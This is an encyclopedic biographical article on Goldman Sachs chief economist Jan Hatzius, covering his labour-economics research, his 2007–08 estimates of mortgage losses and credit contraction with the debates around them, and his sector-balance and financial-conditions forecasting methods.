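# Jan Hatzius: career, forecasts and the path to Goldman Sachs's research on generative AI

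## From labour economics at Oxford to head of research at Goldman Sachs

Jan Hatzius is a German economist who has worked for the investment bank Goldman Sachs since 1997. Before that he did academic research in labour economics, studying how employers respond when workers are cheaper elsewhere. He is the bank's chief economist, and since March 2020 he has also run Global Investment Research (GIR), the division that publishes its research on economies, markets and companies. He became well known for his gloomy forecasts of American mortgage losses in 2007 and 2008. Since 2023 economists working under him have published widely quoted estimates of how generative AI might affect jobs and growth.

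### What a bank's chief economist does

The chief economist of an investment bank forecasts growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and explains those forecasts in research read mostly by people at pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and other asset managers. Wall Street calls these firms the buy side because they buy securities, and calls the research that banks write for them sell-side research. Journalists and central bankers also read it, usually without being customers.

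Clients mainly want the part of such a forecast that differs from everyone else's. Goldman Sachs' *The Global Economy Forecast to Post Sturdy Growth in 2026*, for example, puts world growth in 2026 at 2.8%, against a consensus forecast of 2.5%. Market prices already reflect roughly what most forecasters expect, so an investor can profit from Goldman's forecast only where it differs from the consensus and turns out to be right. This gives sell-side economists a reason to look for disagreement. In a company interview, Goldman Sachs' *Jan Hatzius on Forecasting During a Pandemic, TV Tips and More* (2021), Hatzius openly described GIR's mission as ambitious research "with out-of-consensus conclusions", delivered fast. He added that analysts should admit they will not be right every time.

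Clients have traditionally paid for this research indirectly. They send their orders to the bank's trading desks, and the income from those trades covers the analysts' salaries. European rules that took effect in 2018 made many asset managers pay for research separately from trading, though regulators have since relaxed them. Goldman does not report research as a separate business in its accounts. Goldman Sachs' *Business Segments* lists Global Banking & Markets, Asset & Wealth Management and Platform Solutions. GIR brings in revenue through the trading and client relationships it supports.

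The arrangement creates an obvious conflict of interest. Investment bankers want fees from the same companies that analysts rate, and traders hold positions that a report can help or hurt. Goldman's research began in the 1930s as a purely internal service, according to *The History of Goldman Sachs Research* (George-Joseph, 2025). By the 1950s, specialists were writing for brokers, dealers and clients. After the technology-share crash of 2000, American regulators accused several large banks of publishing flattering reports on companies to win their business. Ten firms, including Goldman, settled in 2003 for about $1.4 billion. They also agreed to keep investment bankers out of decisions about analysts' pay and coverage, and to stop taking analysts along when they pitched for deals.

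Those terms bear most directly on people who recommend shares. An economist who forecasts GDP has no listed company to please, so the barrier between research and trading matters more to Hatzius's work. Traders are not supposed to see a market-moving report before clients do, but they may bet against it once it is out. A GIR forecast therefore gives the view of its economists, not an indication of how the bank has invested its own money.

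### Oxford, London and the economics of relocation

Goldman Sachs's 2023 biography, *Jan Hatzius*, lists an Oxford DPhil in economics, as well as degrees from Germany's Kiel Institute for the World Economy and, in the United States, the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He completed the doctorate in 1995 under Stephen Nickell, a British economist known for his work on unemployment. Accounts of his earlier degrees differ, and Goldman's wording is consistent with both versions. *Jan Hatzius*, an entry on the French market-data site Zonebourse, lists an undergraduate degree from Wisconsin. Elsewhere the Wisconsin degree is listed as a master's, alongside a Diplom, the traditional German first degree, from Hamburg.

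From Oxford he went to the London School of Economics as a research officer at its Centre for Economic Performance. Germans were then debating *Standort Deutschland*, their country's standing as a place to produce. In *Foreign Direct Investment, Capital Formation and Labour Costs*, Hatzius (1996) started from the newspapers' complaint that German companies were investing abroad because wages at home were high. Two of the papers that came out of his time in London test whether firms replace workers at home with cheaper ones elsewhere.

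The more direct test used Swedish multinationals. In *Domestic jobs and foreign wages*, Hatzius (1998) estimated labour demand equations, which relate a firm's employment to its labour costs, and included costs both in Sweden and abroad. When foreign labour cost more, the firms employed more people in Sweden and fewer abroad. Swedish and foreign workers were therefore substitutes, and a fall in foreign wages would tend to reduce employment in Sweden.

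Later work supports the direction of that result but complicates the popular view that jobs move abroad for cheap labour. In *Swedish Multinationals and Competition from High‐ and Low‐Wage Locations*, Braconier and Ekholm (2000) found some substitution between Swedish jobs and jobs in other rich countries, but none with jobs in poor ones. *Location Choice and Employment Decisions* compared German and Swedish multinationals and again found the strongest substitution with affiliates in Western Europe. Low wages further east did affect German firms, though. A 1% wider wage gap with Central and Eastern Europe was associated with 900 fewer jobs at German parent companies and 5,000 more at their affiliates in the region.

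Hatzius (2000), in *Foreign direct investment and factor demand elasticities*, asked more broadly whether removing barriers to foreign direct investment (FDI), meaning investment in businesses abroad that the investor controls, had made labour costs matter more for investment and jobs at home. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Higher wages reduce employment by making firms produce less and use more machinery. They may also make firms leave the country, and Hatzius expected this effect to grow as barriers fell.

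The model in his 1996 working paper is simple. Producing a unit takes labour costing *c_h* at home and *c_f* abroad. Shipping between the countries costs *t*, and each firm bears its own extra cost *φ* of producing away from home, which covers everything from ownership rules to managers' unfamiliarity with the place. A firm serving its home market stays as long as

*c_h − c_f ≤ t + φ*.

If *φ* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the share of firms that stay is

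*N[(μ + t − (c_h − c_f)) / σ]*,

where *N* is the standard normal cumulative distribution. When *μ* is high, hardly any firm is close to the point of leaving, and a small wage rise moves almost nobody. As *μ* falls, more firms bunch near that point. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let *t* be 5, *σ* 10 and the existing labour-cost gap 10. With an average barrier of 30, one further unit of cost at home drives out about 0.2% of firms. With an average barrier of 15, it drives out about 2.5%.

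Hatzius first looked at investment flows between Britain or Germany and their partner countries in *Foreign Direct Investment, Capital Formation and Labour Costs* (1997), an earlier version of the published article. The data cover British manufacturing from 1979 to 1993 and the whole German economy from 1982. He used unit labour cost, which measures pay relative to productivity, because high wages need not deter investors if workers produce correspondingly more. He estimated that a 1% rise in British unit labour costs would raise annual outflows by £74 million and cut inflows by £65 million, a combined £139 million, or 1.7% of British manufacturing investment in 1993. In Germany the effect was clear only for partners inside the European Community, and equalled 0.3% to 0.7% of total investment excluding housing.

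These figures depend heavily on comparisons between countries. When Hatzius controlled for fixed differences in each direction of each bilateral flow, leaving only changes over time, the British coefficient fell from about 0.54 to 0.3 and was no longer statistically significant. The German estimates also lost significance, although their size changed less. He warned that his calculation of the effect on home investment gave an upper bound, partly because he assumed that every factory built abroad because of high wages would otherwise have been built at home, when some would not have been built at all.

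So he ran a second test on domestic investment, industry by industry, comparing 1970–80, when FDI was low, with 1981–91, when it was much higher. In the version that strips out economy-wide shocks, a 1% rise in unit labour costs lowered British manufacturing investment by about 0.1% in the first period and 0.5% in the second. In Germany, the reduction grew from roughly zero to 0.8%. Allowing for slow adjustment, he estimated that the long-run elasticity rose by 0.86 in Britain and 2.60 in Germany. He noted that a statistical bias Nickell had described in 1981 would make such long-run effects look too small.

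Much besides FDI changed between the 1970s and the 1980s, so comparing the two decades cannot by itself identify the cause. The breakdown by industry helps. Labour costs began to reduce investment most clearly in industries with heavy FDI, such as chemicals, while in British industries with little FDI their effect weakened, if anything. But the evidence for industries with moderate FDI was weak, and in low-FDI German industries the result depended on whether he controlled for economy-wide shocks. The paper makes a good case that openness strengthened the link between wages and investment, but its estimates of how much are far less secure. Hatzius concluded cautiously that workers would lose bargaining power and that unemployment might rise until wage-setters adjusted.

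He also published a paper with Anne Gauthier in 1997 that compared family benefits and fertility across countries over time. It is one of a group of studies suggesting that the French benefit system may add 0.1 to 0.2 children per woman.

### From Frankfurt to the head of GIR

Hatzius joined Goldman's Frankfurt office in 1997 as an associate economist and transferred to New York in 1999, where his job included appearing on television. In the 2021 interview he recalled one of his first appearances, on the morning after the 2000 presidential election. He was exhausted after staying up most of the night watching the projected winner in Florida change, and he had little to discuss except disputed ballots.

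Goldman made him a managing director in 2004. In 2005 he succeeded William Dudley as chief US economist and became responsible for the bank's forecasts of the American economy and of the Federal Reserve's next moves. He held that post when he published his estimates of mortgage losses. Hatzius counts Dudley, who later became president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, among his influences. In October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Goldman named Hatzius a partner. The title dates from when partners owned the firm, and it is still the highest rank below the executive suite.

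His responsibilities became global in January 2011. Jim O'Neill had been head of global economics, commodities and strategy research until he left to chair Goldman Sachs Asset Management, and the bank divided up his job, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Institutional Investor. Hatzius took charge of economics and Dominic Wilson became chief markets economist, which put forecasts of the economy and of market prices, which depend on each other, under different people. The two together ran economics, commodities and strategy research in the Americas, while Jeff Currie and Peter Oppenheimer took responsibility for Europe.

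Hatzius's firm-wide title of chief economist dates from the 2011 reorganisation. An older version of the bank's biography, Goldman Sachs' *Jan Hatzius*, lists it alongside the post of head of Global Economics and Markets Research, which he held until 2020. Zonebourse says he became chief economist in 1999, but that cannot be right if the title means what it does today, because Dudley still led US economics then and O'Neill kept the global role for more than another decade.

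In March 2020, as governments were shutting down their economies, Hatzius took over all of GIR. He already led its "macro" teams, and now he also led the analysts who study individual companies, whom Goldman calls its "micro" side. He called the timing "pretty crazy" and said that only one other month in his 24 years of forecasting, September 2008, compared. He said the division's other leaders ran enough of it to leave him time for the forecast.

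Hatzius said the 2008 crisis was not entirely a surprise, because financial imbalances had been building for years, while the pandemic came "largely out of the blue". In March 2020 his team switched to forecasting a plunge followed by a strong recovery, and analysts across the division worked the new numbers into their investment recommendations. In a company publication, Hatzius judged it "the right call". The broad shape of the forecast was correct for the United States, where output collapsed in the spring of 2020 and passed its previous peak in 2021.

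As head of GIR, he also decides what the division studies. He told the same interviewer about The Bigger Picture, a new series on subjects that bear less directly on market prices, such as inequality, race, gender and climate change. Its first report, *Black Womenomics*, started from the finding that the median Black woman in the United States has 90% less wealth than the median white man, and attributed two-thirds of the gap to earnings.

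Hatzius still holds both jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations introduced him as chief economist and head of Global Investment Research at a June panel, *World Economic Update* (2026). According to Goldman Sachs's current biography, *Jan Hatzius*, he sits on the bank's Management Committee and Firmwide Client Franchise Committee, and advises the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. His two roles make it harder to tell which of the bank's research is his own work. As chief economist he writes forecasts under his own name, usually with a team, and as head of research he is responsible for many reports that other people wrote.

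## The 2007–08 forecasts of mortgage losses and shrinking credit

On 15 November 2007 Hatzius, then Goldman's chief US economist, sent clients a note about the mortgage market. American home prices were falling and defaults were rising, especially on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. He estimated that mortgage credit losses, the money lenders and investors do not recover when borrowers default, would reach about $400 billion. Wong reported in *$2 trillion lending crunch seen* that Hatzius compared this with about 2.5% of the value of the US stock market, roughly what shareholders lose on one bad day. Shares had fallen that far many times without causing a recession, and Hatzius wanted to explain why the same loss on mortgages might cause one.

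### Why lenders shrink by more than they lose

His explanation was leverage, which is a financial institution's total assets divided by its equity. Equity is the owners' capital, and it absorbs losses. A bank with assets of 100, debts of 90 and equity of 10 has leverage of 10. If it loses 1 on mortgages, it still owes 90, so the owners bear the whole loss. Assets fall to 99, equity falls to 9 and leverage rises to 11. To bring leverage back to 10, the bank has to sell assets worth 9 and repay 9 of debt, so a loss of 1 ends up reducing its assets by 10, to 90. If many banks sell at once, they also push down the prices of the assets they still hold, and so lose more.

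Most shareholders have no reason to react this way. A household or pension fund that bought shares without borrowing loses money when their price falls, but no creditor forces it to sell. Greenlaw, Hatzius and colleagues later calculated in *Leveraged Losses* (2008) that banks, brokers and similar investors held less than 1.3% of American shares but about half of American mortgage debt.

In the November note, Hatzius therefore assumed that leveraged lenders would suffer $200 billion of the $400 billion in losses, and multiplied by 10 to get a $2 trillion cut in lending. Dolan's *U.S. could face $2 trillion lending shock* reported that this equalled 7% of all debt owed by Americans outside the financial sector. Hatzius thought the cut could produce a "substantial recession" if it happened within one year, or a long period of weak growth if it took two to four. Strictly, $200 billion of the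 $2 trillion is the loss itself, and lenders would have to cut the other $1.8 trillion.

For this sum, Hatzius assumed that lenders raised no new capital and kept their leverage unchanged. He said that some might sell stakes to outside investors, and that regulators might persuade strong banks to go on lending. According to a Barron's article reproduced in Ritholtz's *The Big Threat of Mortgage Credit Losses* (2007), he doubted that those banks would keep lending for long.

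### From foreclosures to growth in "Leveraged Losses"

Three months later Hatzius developed the rough calculation into a conference paper with David Greenlaw of Morgan Stanley, Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago and Hyun Song Shin of Princeton. They first re-estimated the losses. Goldman's bank analysts had projected $243 billion by assuming that recent mortgages would default at the same pace as older ones, but the detailed records began in the mid-1990s and included no national fall in home prices. When they raised the default assumptions to allow for such a fall, they got about $400 billion. Market prices of insurance on subprime bonds implied losses of $371 billion on subprime loans alone, though those prices probably also included a premium for bearing risk.

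They also looked at California, Massachusetts and Texas, where home prices had fallen by 10% to 15% during the 1980s and 1990s. The share of mortgages entering foreclosure each quarter had roughly tripled in all three. A similar national bust would raise it from 0.4% to 1.2% before it gradually came down. Over seven years, or 28 quarters, it would average 0.48 percentage points above normal. The rest is multiplication:

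- 28 × 0.48% ≈ 13.5% of all mortgages.
- 13.5% × $11 trillion of mortgages ≈ $1.5 trillion entering foreclosure.
- $1.5 trillion × 55–60% ending in repossession × 50% lost on each ≈ $400 billion.

The last line gives $410 billion to $450 billion, which they rounded down. Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed the paper at the conference. In *On "Leveraged Losses"* (2008), he found it striking that three such different methods gave similar answers. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the authors had adjusted the first estimate by judgement and called their own assumptions "extremely arbitrary".

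Their estimate of how far lenders would shrink was again about $2 trillion, but they reached it differently. If *L* is the loss, *E* the lenders' original equity, *k* the share of the loss that they replace with new capital and *μ* their new leverage divided by their old leverage, then their assets after the adjustment, as a share of their assets before it, are

*μ × [1 − (1 − k) × L/E]*.

Hatzius and his co-authors put lenders' total assets at $20.5 trillion and their equity at $2.05 trillion. With no new capital and no change in leverage, a $200 billion loss would shrink those assets by $2 trillion, the same figure as in the November note. In the paper's main case, lenders replaced half the loss with new capital, which on its own would halve the contraction to $1 trillion. But lenders also cut leverage by 5%, which brought the contraction back up to $1.98 trillion. Hatzius and his co-authors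 admitted that the 5% was arbitrary. Other combinations of new capital and changes in leverage gave results from no contraction to $3.85 trillion.

Greenlaw and colleagues had a reason to expect leverage to fall. Banks use a measure called value at risk to estimate a loss that they should rarely exceed. If a bank holds just enough equity to cover that loss, its leverage is the inverse of its value at risk per dollar of assets. When markets become riskier, value at risk rises and the bank has to shrink. Value at risk at four large investment banks had doubled between May 2006 and November 2007, yet Greenlaw and colleagues found that the banks' balance sheets had not shrunk. They suspected that banks were lending against their will. Investment vehicles that the banks had set up off their books could no longer borrow from investors and were drawing on emergency credit lines. The banks then cut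 the lending they could still control, including loans to each other.

Much of the $1.98 trillion was money that financial institutions owed one another, as when a bank holds bonds issued by the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Those claims cancel out across the sector as a whole. The sector can fund its lending to everyone else only with its own equity, about 10% of assets, and outside money such as household deposits, about 36%. These total 46%, so credit to households and businesses would shrink by 46% of $1.98 trillion, or $910 billion.

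Finally, the authors estimated how a $910 billion reduction in credit would affect the economy. That reduction equalled three percentage points of growth in debt outside the financial sector. Debt and GDP rise and fall together partly because people borrow more in good times, so the authors used two indicators of banks' willingness to lend to isolate changes in the supply of credit. They estimated that each point less debt growth eventually lowered GDP growth by 0.44 points, so three points less would lower it by about 1.3. They gave a range of 1 to 1.5 points over a year.

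The estimated effect of credit on the economy was the weakest part of the forecast, with a standard error about half the size of the estimate. Mishkin also noticed that the paper's correction had moved the estimate in the wrong direction. If a strong economy causes borrowing, removing that influence should have made the effect of credit smaller, but it had doubled. He suspected that banks were lending less because they expected a weak economy, in which case the indicators did not isolate the supply of credit. He thought other lenders might fill some of the gap, but also that the damage could be larger than 1.3 points because the market for bundling loans into securities was breaking down at the same time.

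The paper recommended helping banks raise equity and encouraging them to cut dividends, since cheap central bank loans alone will not make a bank lend more if it is short of capital. When Hatzius cited the paper later that year, he gave its assumed losses as $500 billion and the effect on growth as 1.5 percentage points.

### The Brookings estimate

Hatzius presented his own estimate next, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 11 September 2008, four days before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The conference draft, which Calculated Risk (2008) excerpted in *Hatzius*, put losses at $636 billion if home prices fell another 10%. By publication, he had made a further fall of 15% his central case and raised his loss estimate to $750 billion.

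In *Beyond Leveraged Losses*, Hatzius used a new method, drawing on quarterly data from 1998 to mid-2008 for all fifty states and Washington, D.C., giving him nearly 2,000 observations on each of four types of mortgage. He related the logarithm of the foreclosure rate to its own recent values and to changes in home prices over the current and previous three quarters. He also controlled for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected every state in the same quarter, such as a general decline in lending standards. For each 1% fall in home prices, foreclosures rose by 8.4% to 10.8%, depending on the type of mortgage, before allowing for their tendency to stay high once they had risen. State unemployment added almost nothing to the prediction, so he left it out.

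A further 15% fall in home prices implied 8.3 million foreclosure starts from 2007 to 2012. To estimate the losses, Hatzius assumed that 85% of these would end in a loss to the lender, and that lenders would lose roughly 60% of a subprime loan and 40% of a better one. The estimated losses were $550 billion if prices fell only a further 5%, and $1.02 trillion if they fell a further 25%.

Hatzius claimed only that his estimates of mortgage losses gave an order of magnitude. He could not determine from the data how often foreclosures would lead to losses, or how large those losses would be, if home prices kept falling. He also could not separate the effect of falling prices on foreclosures from the effect of foreclosures on prices. He assumed that most of the badly underwritten and fraudulent loans had already defaulted, which he called relatively optimistic. Without this assumption, his projected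 foreclosure rates would have been 8% to 21% higher.

He then followed the earlier paper's method with harsher inputs. American banks would lose $450 billion on mortgages and $312 billion on other loans. New capital would offset half of these losses and lower taxes another quarter. Multiplying the remainder by leverage of 10.9 gave a contraction of about $2.1 trillion. He also assumed that banks would become more cautious and cut leverage by 10%, which added $1.7 trillion, nearly half of the total. For the share of bank assets that consisted of credit to households and businesses, he used a higher figure than before, 63%.

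| | November 2007 | February 2008 | Autumn 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mortgage losses | $400 billion | $400 billion | $750 billion |
| Leveraged lenders' losses | $200 billion | $200 billion | $762 billion, including other loans |
| New capital, as a share of losses | None | 50% | 50%, plus 25% from lower taxes |
| Cut in leverage | None | 5% | 10% |
| Fall in lenders' assets | $2 trillion | $1.98 trillion | $3.81 trillion |
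| Fall in their credit to households and businesses | No estimate | $910 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Effect on GDP growth | No estimate | −1.3 points over one year | −2.6 points a year for two years |

The 2.6 points also reflect changes outside the banks. Hatzius spread the $2.4 trillion over two years, added $525 billion a year for the collapse in sales of securities backed by loans, and subtracted $250 billion a year because he expected the government to use Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support mortgage lending. Together, these amounts would lower credit growth by six points a year. The 2.6-point estimate covered only the initial effect on spending in 2008 and 2009. It left out further damage from rising unemployment or weaker world trade, and any other government action to limit the damage.

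Donald Kohn (2008), then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, accepted the basic account in *Comments on "Financial Regulation in a System Context"* and agreed that banks had a long way to go in repairing their balance sheets. But he questioned whether the relationship between debt and GDP was stable enough to use in forecasts. He would have estimated the effect on GDP directly from signs of tighter lending.

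### When he warned and when he predicted a recession

Hatzius had been warning about housing for at least two years before the November note. In a November 2005 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in *Read it here first* (Ritholtz, 2005), he predicted that the cash Americans took out of their homes would fall from $834 billion in 2005 to $645 billion in 2007, and that their spending would weaken. By early 2006 he thought homes were about 20% overvalued, but Foust (2006) reported in *Is US housing 20% overvalued?* that he mainly expected prices to stay flat until incomes caught up.

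He also forecast that weak housing would make the Fed cut interest rates by a full percentage point in 2007, according to a blog post at the time by the property appraisers Miller Samuel. The Fed did cut by that much, from 5.25% to 4.25%, although it did not start until September. Goldman was less accurate about construction. In October 2006 its economists thought that home building had already fallen close to the level that population growth justified, according to *Housing and the Economy* (Calculated Risk, 2006), but building kept falling until 2009.

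In late November 2007, twelve days after the $2 trillion note, Hatzius still thought the economy would narrowly escape a recession. He put the odds of one in 2008 at about 40%, in a report excerpted in *Goldman Sachs on Housing* (Calculated Risk, 2007).

Goldman first forecast a recession outright on 9 January 2008. Hatzius wrote that recession had arrived or would very soon. Economists at Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch had already forecast one, according to the Daily Herald's *Goldman Sachs warns of recession*, while Lehman's economists still put the chance at 35%, as IndustryWeek reported in *Are We There Yet?*. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, later decided that the recession had begun in December 2007, so Goldman had recognised it early, but only after it started.

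### The forecasts against events

Hatzius's most accurate forecasts were of home prices. In November 2007 he expected them to fall by 15% if the economy avoided recession and by as much as 30% if it did not, and in January 2008 Goldman forecast a fall of 20% to 25% (Calculated Risk, 2008, *More on Goldman Recession Call*). The national Case-Shiller index eventually fell by about 27%. The central case in his Brookings paper assumed a further 15% fall between mid-2008 and mid-2009, and the index as published at the time fell by 14.9%. The paper also assumed that prices would then rise by 3% a year, but they did not begin a lasting recovery until 2012.

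Hatzius's $400 billion estimate of losses was too low, as his revision to $750 billion within a year suggests. By autumn 2008, he had counted $840 billion of write-downs and provisions at financial institutions worldwide. That figure includes losses on other kinds of loans, and some of the write-downs reflected depressed market prices rather than money that borrowers had already failed to repay. There is no official final total of losses on American mortgages to check the $750 billion estimate against.

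Hatzius's forecasts for the economy were far too mild. In January 2008 he and his colleague Ed McKelvey expected a recession lasting two to three quarters, with GDP falling by only about half a percent, according to CBS News' *Goldman Sachs*. The recession lasted 18 months, and GDP fell by about 4%. Goldman had forecast unemployment of 6.5% for 2009, Reuters reported, but the rate reached 10% that October. Goldman had also expected growth to resume in the last quarter of 2008, when the economy shrank at an annual rate of more than 8%. After the Fed cut rates in April 2008, Hatzius called the financial system's response to lower rates "reassuring", according to RTTNews.

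The Brookings estimate of 2.6 points a year is harder to judge. GDP barely grew in 2008 and fell by about 2.6% in 2009, so average growth was nearly four points below a normal rate of about 2.5%. Lost credit could plausibly explain 2.6 of those points. But collapsing construction, poorer households and falling exports also reduced growth, while government spending and bank rescues supported it, and these effects cannot be separated using total GDP alone. Much of 2008 was also over by the time Hatzius published. His forecasts helped win him professional prizes, and events supported his explanation of how mortgage losses would spread, but those events do not confirm the size of the effect he calculated.

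### Ben Stein and Goldman's own bets

Ben Stein, an economist and comic actor who wrote a column for the New York Times, made the best-known attack on Hatzius's November note. On 2 December 2007 he argued that the losses were small compared with total credit or GDP. In a passage quoted in Salon's *Ben Stein* (2009), he wrote that since the Second World War lenders had cut back enough to stall growth only when the central bank intended it. He dismissed the note as a call to be afraid and said it ignored the lessons of history.

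The economist Dean Baker replied in The American Prospect's *Defending Goldman Sachs* that home prices had just risen faster than ever before, which made an unusually large fall plausible. Stein trusted the Fed to keep banks supplied with money, but Baker pointed out that the Fed was supposed to lend to solvent banks, not give money to insolvent ones. He added that Japan had stagnated for more than a decade after its own property bubble burst. Within a year, events had proved Hatzius right on this part of the argument.

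Stein also questioned Goldman's motives, writing that Hatzius's research was "mostly about selling fear" and helped the bank profit from bets on falling prices. He complained that Goldman had sold mortgage securities to investors while shorting, or betting against, such securities. NPR's *Ben Stein Rips Goldman Sachs over Subprime Mess* noted that Stein owned Goldman shares. Salmon (2007), in *Ben Stein Watch*, answered that Goldman had sold the securities in question in mid-2006 and made its large profits from shorting a year later. He added that economists' notes do not move markets, though Reuters, Bloomberg and CNN had all reported Hatzius's note.

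In a letter Salmon quoted a week later, former Goldman partner Lee Vance compared Stein's theory to thinking that people who buy life insurance want to die. Vance argued that investment banks do better in a strong economy. That is a fair point about Goldman as a whole, but its mortgage traders could still gain from a fall in their own market. Yvette Kantrow, an editor at TheDeal.com, took a middle position in a column quoted in *Bueller?* (Roush, 2007). She found it hard to imagine that Goldman's economists and traders had no influence on each other.

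Hatzius was warning about housing in 2005. Goldman built its large short position only around February 2007, according to a history of the firm by Charles Ellis discussed in the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs' survival in Wall Street jungle*. This order of events is the best evidence that Hatzius did not invent his pessimism to suit the traders. The traders may have listened to him, which would be an ordinary use of research. It is unclear from the dates whether the short position later made the bank keener to publicise his gloomiest estimates.

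Official inquiries later confirmed much of what Stein had said about the trading. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that Goldman's net bet against mortgages had peaked at $13.9 billion in June 2007, and that the bank had kept selling mortgage investments to clients. In 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission fraud case, and acknowledged giving investors incomplete information about a mortgage investment called Abacus. In 2016 it agreed to a settlement of about $5 billion over mortgage securities it had sold between 2005 and 2007. None of these cases included an accusation that Hatzius had slanted his forecasts.

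## His business-cycle methods and his record since the crisis

Hatzius's mortgage forecasts traced a single kind of loss through lenders' balance sheets, but for ordinary forecasting he has long relied on two broader tools. The first is sector financial balances, the difference between what each part of the economy earns and what it spends, which help him judge whether spending will rise or fall. The second is a financial conditions index, which combines market prices into one number that indicates how much they will support or restrain growth.

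### Who spends more than they earn

A sector's financial balance is its income minus its spending, including investment in things like houses and factories. The usual division is between the private sector (households and firms), the government and foreigners. Because one sector's spending is another's income, the three balances always sum to zero:

*private balance + government balance + foreign balance = 0*.

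In an imaginary country with a GDP of 100, households and firms have 80 left after tax and spend 76, a surplus of 4. The government collects 20 and spends 27, a deficit of 7. Foreigners sell the country goods worth 13 and buy goods worth 10 from it, a surplus of 3. The three balances add up to 4 − 7 + 3 = 0.

This is true in both booms and recessions, so it is not enough to make a forecast. A forecaster must also judge which balance is out of line and what will happen as it returns to normal. If households and firms try to save more by spending less, they reduce each other's incomes, and tax revenue and imports fall too. Casadio and Paradiso (2009), in *A Financial Sector Balance Approach and the Cyclical Dynamics*, describe output as the variable that brings the balances back together.

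Hatzius took the approach from Wynne Godley, a British economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, but he first wrote about it as a critic. By 2000 the American private sector was running a large deficit. Godley argued that the long expansion had depended on private spending growing faster than income, and that this could not continue. Hatzius replied in a July 2001 note, "The Un-Godley Private Sector Deficit". Godley and Izurieta (2001) wrote in *As the Implosion Begins . . . ?* that he thought their predictions "overly alarmist" because private debt could safely grow in line with income, and because they had ignored the Federal Reserve's ability to cut interest rates.

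Godley and Izurieta answered that even if the private sector stayed in deficit for five more years, as in one of their simulations, unemployment could still exceed 7% in 2006. They doubted that rate cuts would be strong enough. Their best reply was that if debt rose only as fast as income, borrowers might be safe, but the economy would lose what had driven its growth for a decade.

Each side was partly right. Godley and Izurieta had written that the United States was probably already in recession, and Hatzius disagreed, but a recession had begun that March. After deep interest rate cuts and a large swing in the government budget from surplus to deficit, it proved short and mild, and unemployment averaged 4.6% in 2006. Zezza (2009), in *Fiscal Policy and the Economics of Financial Balances*, agreed that policy had prevented a serious recession, but thought it had only postponed the problem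 and made it worse.

By 2003 Hatzius and his colleagues were using the balances in their own forecasts. Their model, as Casadio and Paradiso describe it, first estimated the balance that each sector would normally run given conditions in financial markets:

- For companies, it used share prices relative to GDP and the extra interest that riskier firms pay to borrow.
- For households, it used share prices again, and long-term interest rates compared with their average over the previous two years, since a fall in rates lets homeowners refinance their mortgages.
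- For trade with foreigners, it used the value of the dollar and a time trend.

The model then compared actual balances with these estimates. If households and firms were saving less than market conditions justified, Goldman expected them to cut spending, which would slow growth. The model also allowed for changes in government taxes and spending.

The statistical support for this model was weak. Casadio and Paradiso re-estimated its equations twelve times, using two methods and two sample periods. They found a stable long-run relationship only once, for households up to early 2003, and it disappeared when they extended the data to 2007. But they kept the general approach, and found in their own work that the corporate balance tended to turn about five quarters before the economy did.

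In late 2012 Hatzius used the balances to make an optimistic forecast. In a note quoted by Pragcap, an investment blog, he wrote that the private sector was running a surplus of 5.5% of GDP, more than three percentage points above its historical average, because households and firms were still paying down debt. He expected spending to grow faster than income as that surplus returned to normal, and economic growth to pick up from the second half of 2013, once the worst of the government's budget cuts had passed. Growth did rise to an annual rate of more than 3% in that half-year, although output fell in early 2014.

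He later tested the private balance as a warning of financial crises in *The Private Sector Financial Balance As a Predictor of Financial Crises* (Hatzius, 2018), using data for several countries from 1985 to 2016. Each extra percentage point of private surplus, relative to GDP, was associated with about 24% lower odds of a crisis within three years. The private balance fitted past crises better than either credit growth or the current account, which measures a country's trade and income flows with the rest of the world. Once he included the private balance together with house and share prices, neither credit growth nor the current account added anything statistically significant.

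Many of the crises in that period came in 2007–08, so the sample's 486 observations amount to fewer than 486 independent tests. When Hatzius's team applied the result in August 2018, they called the United States, the euro area and Japan healthy but said that Canada and Britain looked vulnerable, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada should fear this economic indicator flashing red*. Neither country had a banking crisis in the next three years, though a warning of higher risk can be reasonable even if no crisis follows.

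Hatzius said in *Top of Mind* (Nathan and Lipton Galbraith) that private deficits are more dangerous than public ones because governments can still borrow in a crisis. This is most true of countries that borrow in their own currency. Greece, which borrowed in euros, lost access to bond markets in 2010.

### One number for market conditions

The Fed directly controls only very short-term interest rates. Spending depends more on mortgage rates, companies' borrowing costs, share prices and the dollar, which do not always move with those rates. In *Comments on 'Financial Conditions Indexes'* (2010), Dudley recalled that he and his Goldman colleagues built one of the earliest financial conditions indexes for this reason. He and Hatzius described it in a 2000 paper.

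The original index was a weighted sum of a short-term interest rate, a long-term corporate bond yield, the exchange rate and a stock market measure. Goldman weighted each variable by the size of its effect on GDP, which it estimated using the Fed's model of the American economy and its own model. For example, if a one-point rise in corporate yields reduced GDP three times as much as a one-point rise in short-term rates, corporate yields would receive three times the weight. A higher reading means tighter conditions, which restrain growth.

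In *Financial Conditions Indexes* (2010), Hatzius, Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank and three academics, Frederic Mishkin, Kermit Schoenholtz and Mark Watson, tested how well Goldman's index and six others predicted growth. They forecast GDP, employment, industrial production and unemployment two and four quarters ahead, and compared the results with forecasts based only on each series' own past. The existing indexes improved the forecasts after 2000, but on average they did no better than the S&P 500 share index alone.

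The authors then built a new index from 45 variables, adding surveys of lenders and borrowers and the amounts of various kinds of credit. Because financial markets partly reflect recent growth and inflation, the authors first removed the part of each variable that these could explain. They then extracted the movement that the adjusted series had in common.

The new index forecast the 2007–09 downturn better than the older ones. But in the late 1990s it did much worse than the simple forecasts, because it signalled worsening conditions while the economy was booming. Hatzius and his co-authors acknowledged that they had chosen some variables because they had just seen their importance in the crisis. Dudley raised the same concern and added that such a complicated index was hard to update or explain.

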